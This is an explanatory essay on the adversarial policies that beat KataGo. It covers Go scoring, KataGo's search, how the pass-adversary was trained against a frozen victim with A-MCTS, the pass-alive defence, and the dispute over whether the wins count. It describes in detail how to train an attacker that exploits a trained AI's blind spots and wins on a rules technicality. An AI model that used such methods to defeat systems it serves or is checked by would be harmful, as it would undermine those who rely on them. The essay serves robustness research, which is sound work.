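# Adversarial attacks on superhuman Go programs and the question of which wins count

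## Go, its scoring, and how KataGo chooses a move

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, plays far better than human professionals in ordinary games. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beats KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games using only legal moves, though it loses to human amateurs. Go players and researchers disagree on whether every win of this kind should count. Part of the disagreement is about how a game of Go ends and who counts the points.

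### Capture, life and ko

The standard board has 19 by 19 lines, and players put their stones on the crossings, or points. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who occupies the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes all its stones off the board. Because a group is captured as a whole, the loss of one very large group can decide a game.

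An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with a single one-point eye can be captured, because the opponent can fill the liberties outside and then play into the eye. A group with two separate eyes is safe, or "alive", because the opponent cannot fill both in one turn. A stone played in either eye has no liberties of its own, while the group still has one in the other eye. Some groups survive without two eyes in a standoff called seki, where whoever plays first into the shared liberties loses stones. Dead stones are stones still on the board that both players expect could be captured with further play.

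Captures can also repeat. If Black captures a single white stone, White can sometimes capture the stone that took it, which would return the board to its previous position. Players call this a ko, and the basic ko rule forbids the immediate recapture. A superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, so no cycle of any length can keep a game going forever.

### Counting the points

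A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. White then receives komi, a fixed number of points that makes up for Black moving first. The American Go Association sets komi at 7½, while Wang and colleagues used 6½ in their matches, and the half point prevents ties.

Players score Go in one of two ways. Under area scoring, a player gets a point for each of her stones on the board and each empty intersection they surround. Under territory scoring, she gets a point for each surrounded intersection and each stone she has captured. The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* lists the Japanese and Korean rules under territory scoring and the American, Chinese, Ing and New Zealand rules under area scoring. According to Nordic Go Dojo's *Area or territory*, Go reached Japan around the year 700, when Chinese players still counted territory, and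 the Japanese kept that method.

The two counts give almost the same result in most games, but they differ when a player adds a stone inside her own territory. The move loses her a point under territory scoring but leaves her score unchanged under area scoring, which counts the intersection as hers whether it is empty or holds her stone. Under area scoring, she can therefore capture a dead stone without lowering her score.

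Computer Go mostly uses a short ruleset by John Tromp and Bill Taylor. *The game of Go* (Tromp and Taylor, 2014) states it in ten rules. An empty point reaches Black if a path of adjacent empty points leads from it to a black stone, and likewise for White. A player's score is the number of her stones on the board plus the number of empty points that reach only her colour. Every stone still on the board after the second pass counts as alive, whether or not it could have survived further play.

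In an invented example, Black has walled off a four-by-five corner with one hopeless white stone inside. Two people would remove the stone and give Black 20 points. If both sides pass with the stone still there, the 19 empty points reach both colours and score for nobody, and White gets one point for the stone. This shifts the margin by 21 points, in a game where komi is about seven. Black could have prevented it, without losing any points, by capturing the stone before passing.

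This seldom comes up in games between people. According to Wang and colleagues, the players confer after the last pass, agree on which stones are dead and remove them. If they cannot agree, they play on or a referee decides. On the KGS Go server, players using Chinese rules undo and play the position out.

Tromp and Taylor allow this practice in a comment on their rules: after two passes the players may agree on which points to empty, and after four passes in a row the game ends with the board as it stands. Taylor defends leaving it out of the ten rules themselves, which he considers the real ones because they are what a computer or a game theorist needs. He says the comments deal with the convenience and impatience of live players. On this view, agreeing on dead stones is a shortcut to a result that play would have reached anyway. That seems right, but the shortcut depends on both players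 wanting to take it.

A program that has to finish games without a human referee needs a firmer method than agreement between the players. According to its rules page, KataGo uses further play instead. Under territory scoring, two clean-up phases follow the passes. In the second, players earn one point for each move, so they can capture dead stones without losing points for filling their own territory. The designers aimed to match Japanese results in all but a few exotic positions.

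### Groups that survive any number of passes

A computer can establish one kind of safety without judgement. A group is pass-alive if the opponent cannot capture it even when its owner passes every turn. In the diagram, X is a black stone, a dot is an empty point, and the left and bottom sides are edges of the board.

```
X X X X
. X . X
```

The six black stones form one group with two one-point eyes. White can surround it completely and still has no way in, since a white stone in either eye would be without liberties while Black kept the other eye. The group is pass-alive. The next one is not:

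```
X X X X X
. . . . X
```

In normal play this group lives too. If White plays on one of the two middle points, Black answers on the other and has two eyes. But if Black passes every time, White can fill the whole space and capture the group.

David Benson published a method in 1976 for finding pass-alive groups. It starts with all the black groups and all the regions they enclose. A region is vital to a group if every empty point in it is a liberty of that group. The method removes each group with fewer than two vital regions, then removes each region that borders a removed group, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The remaining groups are pass-alive. In the examples above, the method keeps the first group, which has two vital regions, and removes the second, which has only one.

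To save time in KataGo's training, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, used this idea to amend the Tromp-Taylor rules so that a player need not capture enemy stones inside her pass-alive territory. Such territory must border only her own pass-alive groups, and all its points, or all but one, must be directly next to one of those groups. The amendment is too narrow to help Black in the corner of 20 points, because most of those points are not next to the wall. Wang and colleagues ran all their matches under the amended rules, and "Tromp-Taylor" generally refers to them in the dispute over the results.

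### The network and the search

KataGo consists of a neural network and a search that uses it. Given a position, the network's policy head assigns a probability to each possible move, as a first guess at which moves are worth playing. Its value head estimates how likely the player to move is to win. Another head predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. Wu added this head to speed up learning, because a win or loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network evaluated incorrectly.

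Along with the positions of the stones, Wu gives KataGo's network the last five moves, the stones that have only one, two or three liberties, and the areas that are pass-alive. Other inputs describe the game as a whole, including komi, the ko rule and whether a player may capture her own stones. Wang and colleagues add that training also varied between area and territory scoring, and that the network receives these settings as input. One network thus plays under many rulesets, with the current one specified in its input. No configuration was more common in training than amended Tromp-Taylor, but Wu put its share at a few per cent of the data on a strict count, or 10 to 20 per cent if one ignores small differences in ko and self-capture.

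KataGo learned by self-play, starting from random moves and using no human games. Its search looks ahead, so it usually finds better moves than the policy head's first guess. Training adjusts the policy head to match the moves the search rated highly and the value head to predict the actual results. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had much more training, at least 15,881 processor-days by their estimate. Wu also gave KataGo a tiny preference for passing when passing and playing on would lead to the same score.

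Before a move, the search grows a tree of possible continuations. Each step begins at the current position and walks down the tree, at every position choosing the move *c* with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here *V* is the average value of the positions the search has already examined beyond that move, *P* is the policy head's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum runs over all the moves available at that position. The first term favours moves that have led to highly valued positions, and the second favours moves that the policy head rates as probable but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, has the network evaluate it, and updates the averages along the path. Each position examined this way counts as a visit,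 and the number of visits measures how much the program has searched. When the budget of visits runs out, KataGo generally plays the move with the most visits. With a budget of one visit, KataGo does not look ahead, and the policy head alone picks the move.

The formula makes the search efficient, but it also makes the search depend on the network's estimates. Suppose the policy head gives a move a probability of one in a thousand. In Wu's settings, an untried move starts with a value up to 0.2 below that of the current position, on a scale from −1 (a sure loss) to 1 (a sure win), and the formula's second term has to make up the difference. If the favoured moves hold their value, the search takes about 35,000 visits to try the unlikely move for the first time. The same value head then evaluates the resulting position. More search corrects many of the network's errors, but it helps least where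 the policy head and the value head are wrong about the same thing.

KataGo makes mistakes, even in positions where a computer can calculate the correct move, so an opponent could in principle exploit them. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested it on endgame puzzles for which an exact solver knows every winning move. On 22 problems from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, a strong KataGo network found a correct move 58.2 per cent of the time without search and 73.6 per cent with 100 visits. Much larger searches did not steadily improve the results. In matches against the solver from an easier set of endgames, KataGo with 500 visits preserved the win 90.8 per cent of the time. Perfect play wins the original problems by only half a point, so even the smallest mistake loses the game, and these figures are weak evidence about ordinary games.

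### What counts as an adversarial policy

In this field, a policy is any procedure for choosing moves. An adversarial policy is one trained to beat a particular opponent, called the victim. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It fell into a contorted heap, yet it won 86 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. Seeing the blocker disrupted the runner's movements, even though the blocker was not in the way. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of the time.

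Gleave and colleagues allowed the attacker to influence what the victim observes only through its own moves in the game. They also held the victim fixed, so that it learned nothing while the attacker trained. This reduces the two-player game to a single-player problem. If the victim always draws its action $a_v$ from the same policy, its reply can be treated as part of the environment, and the next state depends only on the present state and the attacker's action. Standard methods can then train the attacker to find winning actions. The assumption of a fixed victim has some basis in practice, since operators of safety-critical systems commonly test a model and then freeze it.

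The robot attackers had black-box access: they saw only what the victim did. Wang and colleagues gave their Go adversaries gray-box access. The attacker can submit any position to the victim's network and read the output, but cannot read the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. Anyone who can run a copy of KataGo has at least this much access. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Wang and colleagues tracked how much computation their attacks used as well as their win rate, because otherwise simply training KataGo for longer than the victim could count as an attack.

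A player's exploitability is the best possible opponent's win rate against it minus the win rate that perfect play guarantees. Nobody can compute it for Go, which has around $10^{172}$ possible states, but any successful adversary gives a lower bound. If the players draw colours at random, perfect play guarantees a win rate of 0.5 by symmetry. An adversary that wins 97 per cent of such games therefore shows that the victim's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

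A player that was simply stronger could produce the same number, though. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues look for non-transitivity, the rock-paper-scissors pattern in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A rating system that gives each player a single number cannot represent such a loop. Wojciech Czarnecki and others had argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, which gave some reason to expect no loop here. Wang and colleagues found one anyway. Their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals and would easily beat an amateur, and most amateurs beat the adversary.

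## The passing attack: how the first adversary was trained and how it wins

*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) described an adversary that beats KataGo by ending the game early. KataGo passes while some of the adversary's weak stones are still inside its area, and the adversary then passes too, ending the game while it is ahead on points. The team later named this program the pass-adversary.

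The idea for the project came from a board position that Michael Dennis, a member of the team, constructed to defeat KataGo. In a hand-made position that Wang and colleagues published, Black has several separate columns of stones next to a large white group. Black wins by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of the columns, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any other pair. Once connected, the columns surround the white group and Black can capture it. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 48 per cent of the games. A real game would be unlikely to reach such a position, so the team wanted to know whether an opponent could cause a comparable mistake by playing ordinary moves from an empty board.

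### Learning from games against a frozen KataGo

In self-play, one program plays both sides. Wang and colleagues gave one side to a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, and called this victim-play. The adversary and the victim play a complete game, and a referee program scores it. The adversary's network then learns from the game much as KataGo's does in self-play, but only from positions where the adversary was to move, because training on KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate its victim.

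The adversary's network started with random weights. The team had ruled out access to KataGo's weights, so it could not start from a copy of KataGo. The team also saw an advantage in random weights, since a network that already plays good Go may simply get better at Go, while a random one has to explore and may find a weakness.

A beginner loses nearly every game against a strong opponent, and a long run of losses gives it little information about which moves were better. The ownership predictions in KataGo's training method help because the network can learn something about Go from them even when it loses.

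The adversary's network was small, with 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels in each, while the strongest KataGo network it faced had 40 blocks with 256 channels. By the team's measurements, evaluating one position with the larger network takes about 48 times as much arithmetic. Training games used boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, with 35 per cent played on the full 19 by 19 board. The team switched off handicap games, random komi and other variations that make KataGo a better teacher for people but had no use in an attack.

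### Searching with a model of the victim

Before each move the adversary searches, usually with 600 visits. KataGo's own search chooses the opponent's moves the same way it chooses KataGo's. This makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is KataGo, but it would ruin an attack. If a trap works only when the victim passes at a bad moment, a search that gives the victim good replies will hardly ever examine that pass, so it will rate the trap as worthless.

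Wang and colleagues therefore put the victim's network into the adversary's search. They called this method adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS, and built three variants.

The basic variant is A-MCTS-S, where the S stands for "sample". Wherever the victim is to move, the search draws a reply at random according to the probabilities from the victim's policy head. If the policy head gives a pass a probability of 90 per cent in some position, then about nine in ten of the search's walks through that position continue with the pass. Wherever the adversary is to move, the search chooses the move *c* from position *x* that maximises

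$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

This is nearly KataGo's own formula. *P* is the probability from the adversary's policy head, and α sets how readily the search tries moves it has seldom explored. The difference is in *S*, which measures how much the search has explored below a position. It counts finished games and positions where the adversary is to move, but not unfinished positions where the victim is to move. The average value $\bar V$ is taken over the same set, so the search uses the victim's positions only to predict its replies.

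Each visit in A-MCTS-S requires one evaluation by a neural network, either the adversary's or the victim's, depending on whose turn it is. An adversary with 600 visits therefore needs about 600 evaluations per move. The prediction of the victim's moves is essentially exact when the victim plays without search, because such a victim takes its moves from the policy head.

Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change what the position means, but a neural network may give slightly different outputs for the different views. KataGo by default averages its policy predictions over these symmetries. To remove this small remaining mismatch, A-MCTS-S++ does the same when it predicts the victim's moves. A square board has eight such views, so averaging over all of them takes eight evaluations of a victim position instead of one.

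A victim that searches is harder to predict, since its search often rejects the policy head's first choice. A-MCTS-R (R for "recursive") therefore runs the victim's entire search at every position in the tree where the victim is to move. The computation needed for both training and play rises roughly in proportion to the victim's search budget. For example, against a victim with 64 visits, an adversary with 200 visits uses about half of them on the victim's positions. Each move then takes 100 × 64 evaluations for the victim and 100 for the adversary, or about 6,500 in total, compared with 200 under A-MCTS-S. Wang and colleagues included this variant mainly to learn how much a perfect model of the victim would help. They trained the pass-adversary with A-MCTS-S.

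### A curriculum of stronger victims

Even with this search, a random network would have struggled at first against the strongest KataGo. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, so Wang and colleagues could begin with a weaker opponent. The first was checkpoint 127, the strongest KataGo network with 20 blocks. Whenever the adversary won more than half its games, they moved it on to the next opponent. The later opponents were checkpoints 200, 300, 400, 469 and finally 505, which the team called Latest.

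Latest was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. A few larger networks may have been somewhat better, but they had played too few rated games for anyone to be sure. All the victims in this curriculum played without search.

### A typical game

*Pass attack*, a page of sample games from FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of the project, describes the usual course of play. The adversary takes a corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, and then scatters weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them and win by a wide margin, but it passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and the referee declares the adversary the winner.

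Under the amended Tromp-Taylor rules, the adversary's corner counts in full because it contains none of KataGo's stones, while the adversary's scattered stones keep most of KataGo's area from counting. The amendment for pass-alive territory does not help KataGo because its area in these games is not pass-alive, as a co-author explained in the LessWrong discussion of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. He also wrote that the team had trained the adversary in a copy of KataGo's code, under the rules used to train KataGo.

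These games average 95 moves, while professional games typically last about 211. Since the players take turns, each has placed about the same number of stones by the end. Unless one side has captured many, the stones roughly cancel out in the score and the adversary's empty corner decides the result.

The adversary's lead is fragile. In a Reddit thread that the user xutw21 started in November 2022, Adam Gleave discussed a game in which KataGo had White. He pointed out that a single white stone in the adversary's corner, even a hopeless one, would have meant that Black lost that territory too. Neither side would then have had any territory, and White would have won by komi. The adversary therefore has to keep KataGo's stones out of its own corner while scattering stones in KataGo's area, and it has to be ahead on the count when KataGo passes. If KataGo plays on to the end, it captures the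 weak stones and wins.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games against Latest without search. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and it won the other three, in which it did not pass. In every game, KataGo's value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after its last move. On average, the network predicted that KataGo would win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.3.

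The adversary's network evaluated the same games almost perfectly. At the adversary's second-to-last move, its root-mean-square error was under two points, compared with about 223 for KataGo's network (both calculated from the mean squared errors the team reports). Even a small neural network can therefore learn to evaluate such positions, though KataGo's had not.

### Why KataGo passes

Wang and colleagues conjecture that the adversary's games look too different from those KataGo played against itself. Self-play between two strong players may seldom produce a large area full of hopeless stones with both sides about to pass. Commenters in the thread that xutw21 started suggested two reasons. One proposed that the losing side in self-play keeps playing until there is nowhere left to play, so most dead stones are off the board before scoring. Another thought that KataGo's search probably considers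 dropping a stone into enemy territory, finds the refutation and discards the move, so the position never comes up in a training game and the policy head never learns the right answer.

Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses. Testing them would require a count of how often such positions occurred in KataGo's training.

David Wu, KataGo's author, made a more general version of the argument in the same thread. In his view, this kind of training produces superhuman play only in positions that resemble those reached in self-play, and in a game as large as Go that can leave out important ones. His best-known example is Mi Yuting's flying dagger, an opening pattern with unusually many branches and many unusual shapes. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other strong self-play programs, misjudged many of its variations, and experienced human players could exploit those mistakes. KataGo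 plays the pattern well only because Wu added training on variations selected by people.

Overconfidence may also play a part. Kellin Pelrine, who initially argued against the result in the thread and later became a co-author of the paper, wondered whether KataGo gives away territory that it does not need for a win. Gleave thought this quite possible. KataGo also predicts the score, but it mainly tries to maximise its chance of winning. When it estimates that chance at close to 100 per cent, a careless pass seems to make almost no difference.

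The team had switched off "friendly pass", an option that makes KataGo pass more readily for the convenience of human opponents, but KataGo still passed too early.

### Why training led to the pass

During training, the adversary's reward depended only on whether the referee scored the game as a win or a loss, not on the margin. Winning by passing at the right moment brought the same reward as winning by capturing groups, though it takes far less skill.

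The search makes this kind of win easy to find. It evaluates unfinished positions using the network's estimate, which is worthless at the start of training, but it scores finished games by the actual result under the rules. Once the victim has passed, the search needs to examine only the adversary's own pass to determine whether passing wins the game. If it does, training adjusts the value head to rate the preceding positions highly, and later searches favor moves that lead to them. The adversary can thus work backwards from the double pass to the moves that bring it about, without first learning to play well.

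Hand-written programs suggest how close at hand such wins were. Wang and colleagues tested four that learn nothing:

- Random plays any legal move, with equal probability.
- Edge plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as it can.
- Spiral also starts at the edge but follows a fixed anticlockwise order.
- Mirror Go copies the opponent's last move, reflected across a diagonal of the board.

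Checkpoint 127, the first victim in the adversary's curriculum, lost all its games to Edge and Random when it played without search. Both opponents pass if the victim has just passed and a second pass would win. So the first victim would already pass at the wrong moment against random moves, which are roughly what an untrained network plays. This probably gave the adversary its first wins. Training rewarded any win, so the adversary had no incentive to learn a different strategy.

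Latest was harder to beat. Edge did best of the four hand-written programs, winning 45 per cent of its games as White when Latest did not search. These programs usually won because of komi. They scatter stones everywhere, including places where they might have had territory of their own. If neither side has territory and both have about the same number of stones, White wins by the komi points. The programs almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points, because it had learned to keep a corner for itself.

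One of the authors, a weak amateur, tried to copy the adversary by hand. He could not beat KataGo in the configuration used for training and evaluation. He did beat a no-search KataGo program on the KGS server by 18.5 points, but with friendly pass switched on, which makes KataGo more likely to pass. The broad plan is therefore easy to copy, but getting KataGo to pass without that setting seems to depend on details of stone placement that the adversary had learned and the author had not.

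### Result and cost

The best version of the pass-adversary, playing with 600 visits, won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's Latest network when Latest played without search. Even a small amount of search by KataGo stops the attack.

Even without search, the victim is a good player. Wang and colleagues based one of their two estimates of its strength on rankings from the Go server KGS, where three accounts running a slightly older KataGo network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th. The human players near them ranked between 6th and 78th in the European Go Federation's list. This suggests that the victim plays at the level of a top-100 European player, although people may play less carefully online or cheat by using a program.

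The other estimate uses Elo ratings, a scale on which a player 400 points ahead is about a ten-to-one favorite. It starts from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and works down through matches between programs. This gives Latest without search a rating of about 2,738, the level of a weak professional, when the best human player was rated 3,845. The result roughly agrees with the first estimate, although the calculation assumes that results carry over from one opponent to the next, and the adversary's own results show that this can fail.

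Training the adversary took about 20.4 days of computing on a single V100, a graphics processor for data centres. That is 0.13 per cent of what the team estimates it took to train Latest, and the true share may be smaller because the estimate is a lower bound. The adversary played about 92,000 training games, compared with some 57 million for KataGo. Greater skill at Go could hardly explain a win rate of 99.9 per cent after so little training.

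The adversary also specialised in its final victim. For much of its training it won more than 90 per cent of its games against both checkpoint 127 and Latest. As training against Latest continued, its win rate against checkpoint 127 fell to about 22 per cent, although checkpoint 127 is the weaker player. Another adversary, trained against checkpoint 127, did better against that network than against Latest. Both networks were prone to passing too early, but different things triggered it.

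Finbarr Timbers and colleagues had independently developed a similar method, which also uses the opponent's policy during the search. They attacked a private reproduction of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, and won 90 per cent of games against it when it played without search. Wang and colleagues take the two results as evidence that the weakness comes from AlphaZero-style training, not from a programming error in KataGo.

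### The pass-alive defence

To check that passing caused KataGo's losses, Wang and colleagues restricted when it could pass. They left the network unchanged and added a rule to the program. After each search, the program sets the probability of passing to zero unless KataGo has no legal move on the board or its only legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory. In either case, passing cannot change the result. The program finds this territory with an existing KataGo function based on Benson's method.

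The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against Latest with this defence. An appendix to the paper gives the number as 1,600, also without a win. Because the defence changed only when Latest could pass and left its network the same, the experiment is strong evidence that passing early caused Latest's earlier defeats. The hand-written programs also lost to the defended network, except for a very occasional win by Mirror Go.

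The defence makes KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. The defended network won 456 of 1,000 games against the undefended one when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. Equal players would each win about 500. The shortfall of 44 games without search is nearly three standard deviations, so it is probably not chance, but Wang and colleagues reasonably describe the two versions as about equally strong.

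Human opponents would notice the change more, because the defended KataGo has to keep playing long after the result is clear. Its games against a pass-adversary grew from an average of 95 moves to 421. The defence also relies on knowledge of Go that people wrote into the program, whereas KataGo's network learned the game from self-play. In many other settings, nobody would know a simple rule that removes the weakness.

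According to FAR AI, the team added the defence to the victims in later training so that new adversaries would not get stuck on the passing trick. Training against these victims produced the cyclic attack, which also works when KataGo uses search.

The ban on early passes also created a weakness. When only a seki is left to play in, passing is often the right move, because whoever plays there first loses stones, but the defended KataGo is usually not allowed to pass. In one position that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo had Black and a small lead, with a seki in the corner. The undefended version passed and won by 8.5 points. The defended version had to play a stone into the seki, after which White could capture Black's stones there and win by 25.5. The team found this weakness when it trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights. That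 adversary repeatedly set up similar positions to beat the defended KataGo, but it lost to the undefended version.

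## The dispute over whether the passing win counts

Go players objected to the passing win as soon as they saw the sample games, because KataGo had won by their own way of counting. A small invented position shows how much the two counts can differ. X is Black, O is White, a dot is an empty point, and komi is 7.

```
. . . . . . . . .
. . X . . . X . .
. . . . O . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
O O O O O O . X .
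X X X X X O . . .
. . . . X O . . .
. . . . X O . X .
. . . . X O . . .
```

Black holds an area four points high and five wide in the lower left corner, where a wall of 8 stones encloses 12 empty points. Four more black stones are in White's area and cannot avoid capture. White has 11 stones, and the other 46 points are empty. On its turn, White predicts an easy win and passes, and then Black passes too.

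| Scoring method | Black | White | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tromp-Taylor | 12 stones + 12 points = 24 | 11 stones + 7 komi = 18 | Black by 6 |
| KataGo's modified Tromp-Taylor | 12 stones + 12 points = 24 | 11 stones + 7 komi = 18 | Black by 6 |
| Area scoring, dead stones removed | 8 stones + 12 points = 20 | 11 stones + 50 points + 7 komi = 68 | White by 48 |
| Territory scoring, dead stones removed | 12 points = 12 | 50 points + 4 prisoners + 7 komi = 61 | White by 49 |

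Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, White loses because of the four dead stones. The 46 empty points outside the corner form one connected region, which counts for nobody because it touches both colours. If the players take the four stones off, the region grows to 50 points and touches only White, provided White's stones seal off Black's wall. With a gap in the seal, the region would touch the wall and still count for nobody.

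KataGo's modified version gives the same count because the referee could remove the four stones only if they were in White's pass-alive territory, and White has none. If White passed on every turn, Black could fill all the points around White's stones and capture them.

The last two rows differ by a point because Black has played one more stone than White. According to *Definitions (1)*, a page of formal Go rules, this happens in about half of all even games.

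### How players settle dead stones

Rulesets for human play include a step between the last pass and the count. After two passes, the American Go Association's rules require the players to try to agree on the status of every group. The Online Go Server (OGS) has a stone-removal phase under all six rulesets in its *go rules comparison matrix*. The Japanese and Korean rules have special procedures for this phase, and under the other four the players simply agree on which stones to remove.

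Under Chinese rules, players who disagree about which stones are dead can play on. White would then have to capture the four black stones to prove they are dead. Each has four liberties, so White would need 16 moves if Black kept passing. White's score would stay at 61 before komi, because White's stones on the board would rise from 11 to 27 while the empty points around them fell from 50 to 34.

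The American Go Association defends this method as fair because the result depends on the players' own ability to read out the position. The alternative, ruling on each group in principle, would require the players or an official to be able to solve life-and-death problems of any difficulty.

Under Japanese rules White would lose 16 points by playing the same 16 moves, so players agree on which stones are dead and remove them without capturing them. *The Rules of Alternate Play and the End of the Game* notes that the 1989 Japanese rules stop the game after two passes but let the players resume it. If one player asks to resume, the other must accept and moves first, so if Black disputed the four stones, White would move next. KGS does not offer the Japanese system for resolving such disputes, according to its *Supported Rule Sets*.

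The clean-up phases in KataGo's rules would also give White the 61 points shown in the table, but they exist only under territory scoring. Under area scoring, the board is counted immediately after the second pass.

Human rules can also produce the Tromp-Taylor result, but it takes more passes. Under American rules, four passes in a row end the game with every stone still on the board. The British Go Association's *Our Interpretation of AGA Rules* treats this as a provision for one abnormal case, in which the players disagree about a group and both refuse to play it out. If Black disputes the four stones and both players pass again after play resumes, Black wins by 24 to 18. Elsewhere the British Go Association advises a player whose opponent asks for a resumption to play a stone rather than pass, since this loses no points.

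A human White thus gets a warning before losing this way, because Black has to dispute the stones first. Taylor's *A short, concise ruleset of Go* draws a similar distinction through wording. It recommends that once one player has overridden the other's pass, anyone who passes should say "I formally pass" and both players should treat this as binding. Until then, a pass is more like a proposal to stop. Under KataGo's area rules, by contrast, the first pass already lets the opponent end the game.

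There is a case for ending the game this abruptly. *The Rules of Alternate Play and the End of the Game* criticises the Japanese definition as very unclear and argues that a game should end automatically, for example when both players pass in succession, rather than when one of them declares it over. Two programs playing without a human referee need a rule like this.

### "They just beat the server, or the ruleset"

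*Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a 2022 forum thread, began with the worry that people might copy the attack, use it against the bots on OGS and gain ratings they had not earned. The first person to reply said that White, KataGo's colour in the example game, had won. Another poster reported that the server's automatic scoring handled the game without trouble under Chinese rules. OGS does not offer Tromp-Taylor rules, and every ruleset it supports has a stone-removal phase.

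The same poster concluded that the researchers had not really beaten KataGo: "they just beat the server, or the ruleset." The poster saw little difference between this attack and training a bot against a KataGo that cannot pass and eventually has to fill in its own eyes.

That comparison goes too far. A program that cannot pass must eventually fill its own eyes, whereas KataGo chose to pass in the sample games when it had winning moves available. But the poster was right that the win depends on the ruleset. KataGo would have won under any of the rules on OGS if the players had agreed correctly on which stones were dead.

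Much of the argument in 2022 was about whether the researchers had scored KataGo under different rules from the ones it had learned to play under. If they had, the result would show very little about KataGo.

### Which rules KataGo learned

In the Reddit thread that xutw21 started, Kellin Pelrine doubted that KataGo's settings established what the authors thought. The settings give the same result as Tromp-Taylor if the players capture the dead stones first. That did not show that KataGo had learned to capture them, since it might have trained only on a more human version of the rules that did not require it.

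Adam Gleave answered that, according to KataGo's own paper, the program's self-play used Tromp-Taylor rules with an exception for pass-alive territory, and the program was also tested under Tromp-Taylor rules. A commenter, uYExkYKy, asked whether the exception referred to exactly this issue. Pelrine agreed and called it "100% of the exploit". On this view, KataGo had trained in games where it did not have to capture stones inside its territory, and the researchers had then tested it in games where it did.

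This argument fails because the exception does not apply to a loose area like White's in the invented position. The original and modified rules therefore give the same score there. Gleave made the same point about KataGo's territory in one of the published games.

Pelrine then pointed out that the adversary's corner was not pass-alive either, and asked whether both sides should therefore have scored nothing there, leaving KataGo to win by komi. But a player does not need pass-alive territory to score. Pass-alive status only determines whether the referee removes enemy stones before counting.

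This changed Pelrine's mind. The result now looked like more than an exploit of the rules, because KataGo seemed unable to evaluate pass-alive territory properly. Some games also contained groups whose status would change if the opponent played just two moves in a row, in local positions that could easily arise in a real game.

KataGo's code scored the team's games, except those with the hand-written programs. The team scored those with its own script so that it could also test other engines, and it checked that the script's results matched KataGo's.

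The exception has little to do with human practice. An earlier version of KataGo's rules page describes the setting that contains it as a group of optimizations for self-play. The same setting ends a game as soon as every point on the board belongs to a pass-alive group or pass-alive territory, so the program doesn't have to play moves that cannot matter.

One of the paper's authors, who admitted that the team could have explained the rules better, later claimed that the victim would not win the sample games shown in the paper under any area-scoring ruleset that KataGo has ever supported. The network also receives the ruleset as input, so it has the information it needs to distinguish a game with clean-up phases from one without them.

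This answers the charge that the researchers switched the rules, but a commenter raised a narrower objection to the author's description of the loss as one that KataGo "was trained to avoid". The author reasoned that training makes the network imitate the search, which can detect that the pass loses. The commenter replied that such positions may have been too rare in self-play for the network to learn this.

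Both of them may be right. The answer affects how one explains the mistake, though it gives no reason to score the games differently.

KataGo's mixture of rulesets may also be part of the explanation. Passing early in a settled position is correct in a territory game, because capturing dead stones before the clean-up phases loses points, but the same pass can lose an area game. One network has to learn both rulesets, and a setting in its input identifies which one applies. It may have learned to pass early in territory games and then done the same in area games. This is a guess, but one could test it by giving the network the same position under each setting and comparing the probability it assigns to a pass.

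### Copying the trick by hand, and passing to suit people

Early on, Pelrine also suspected that the attack was aimed at the documentation and implementation of the Tromp-Taylor rules and not at the model, because a person seemed able to copy it easily. That premise was only partly true. When one of the authors tried to win by hand, he succeeded only against a bot with friendly pass switched on.

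The conclusion would not follow even if the premise were true, because people can learn all kinds of traps, including ones that exploit a real misjudgement. Giving KataGo more search is a better way to tell a mistake in the documentation from a mistake in the network. When KataGo searches a few moves ahead, the search includes the opponent's reply and the end of the game, which is a loss under the rules in force, so KataGo plays on. If the program had the wrong rules, the search would keep showing that the pass wins. The program therefore had the right rules, and the mistake was in the network's first guess.

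Other readers thought KataGo passed early to suit human opponents. One said it deserved congratulations for playing the game people care about and ignoring the technicalities of computer Go.

KataGo has features for human play, including friendly pass and the ability to propose dead stones for removal on a Go server. Docs.rs' *katago_analysis/rules.rs*, the source code of a third-party library for KataGo, lists friendly pass as a separate setting from the choice between area and territory scoring, so users can switch it off without changing how the game is scored.

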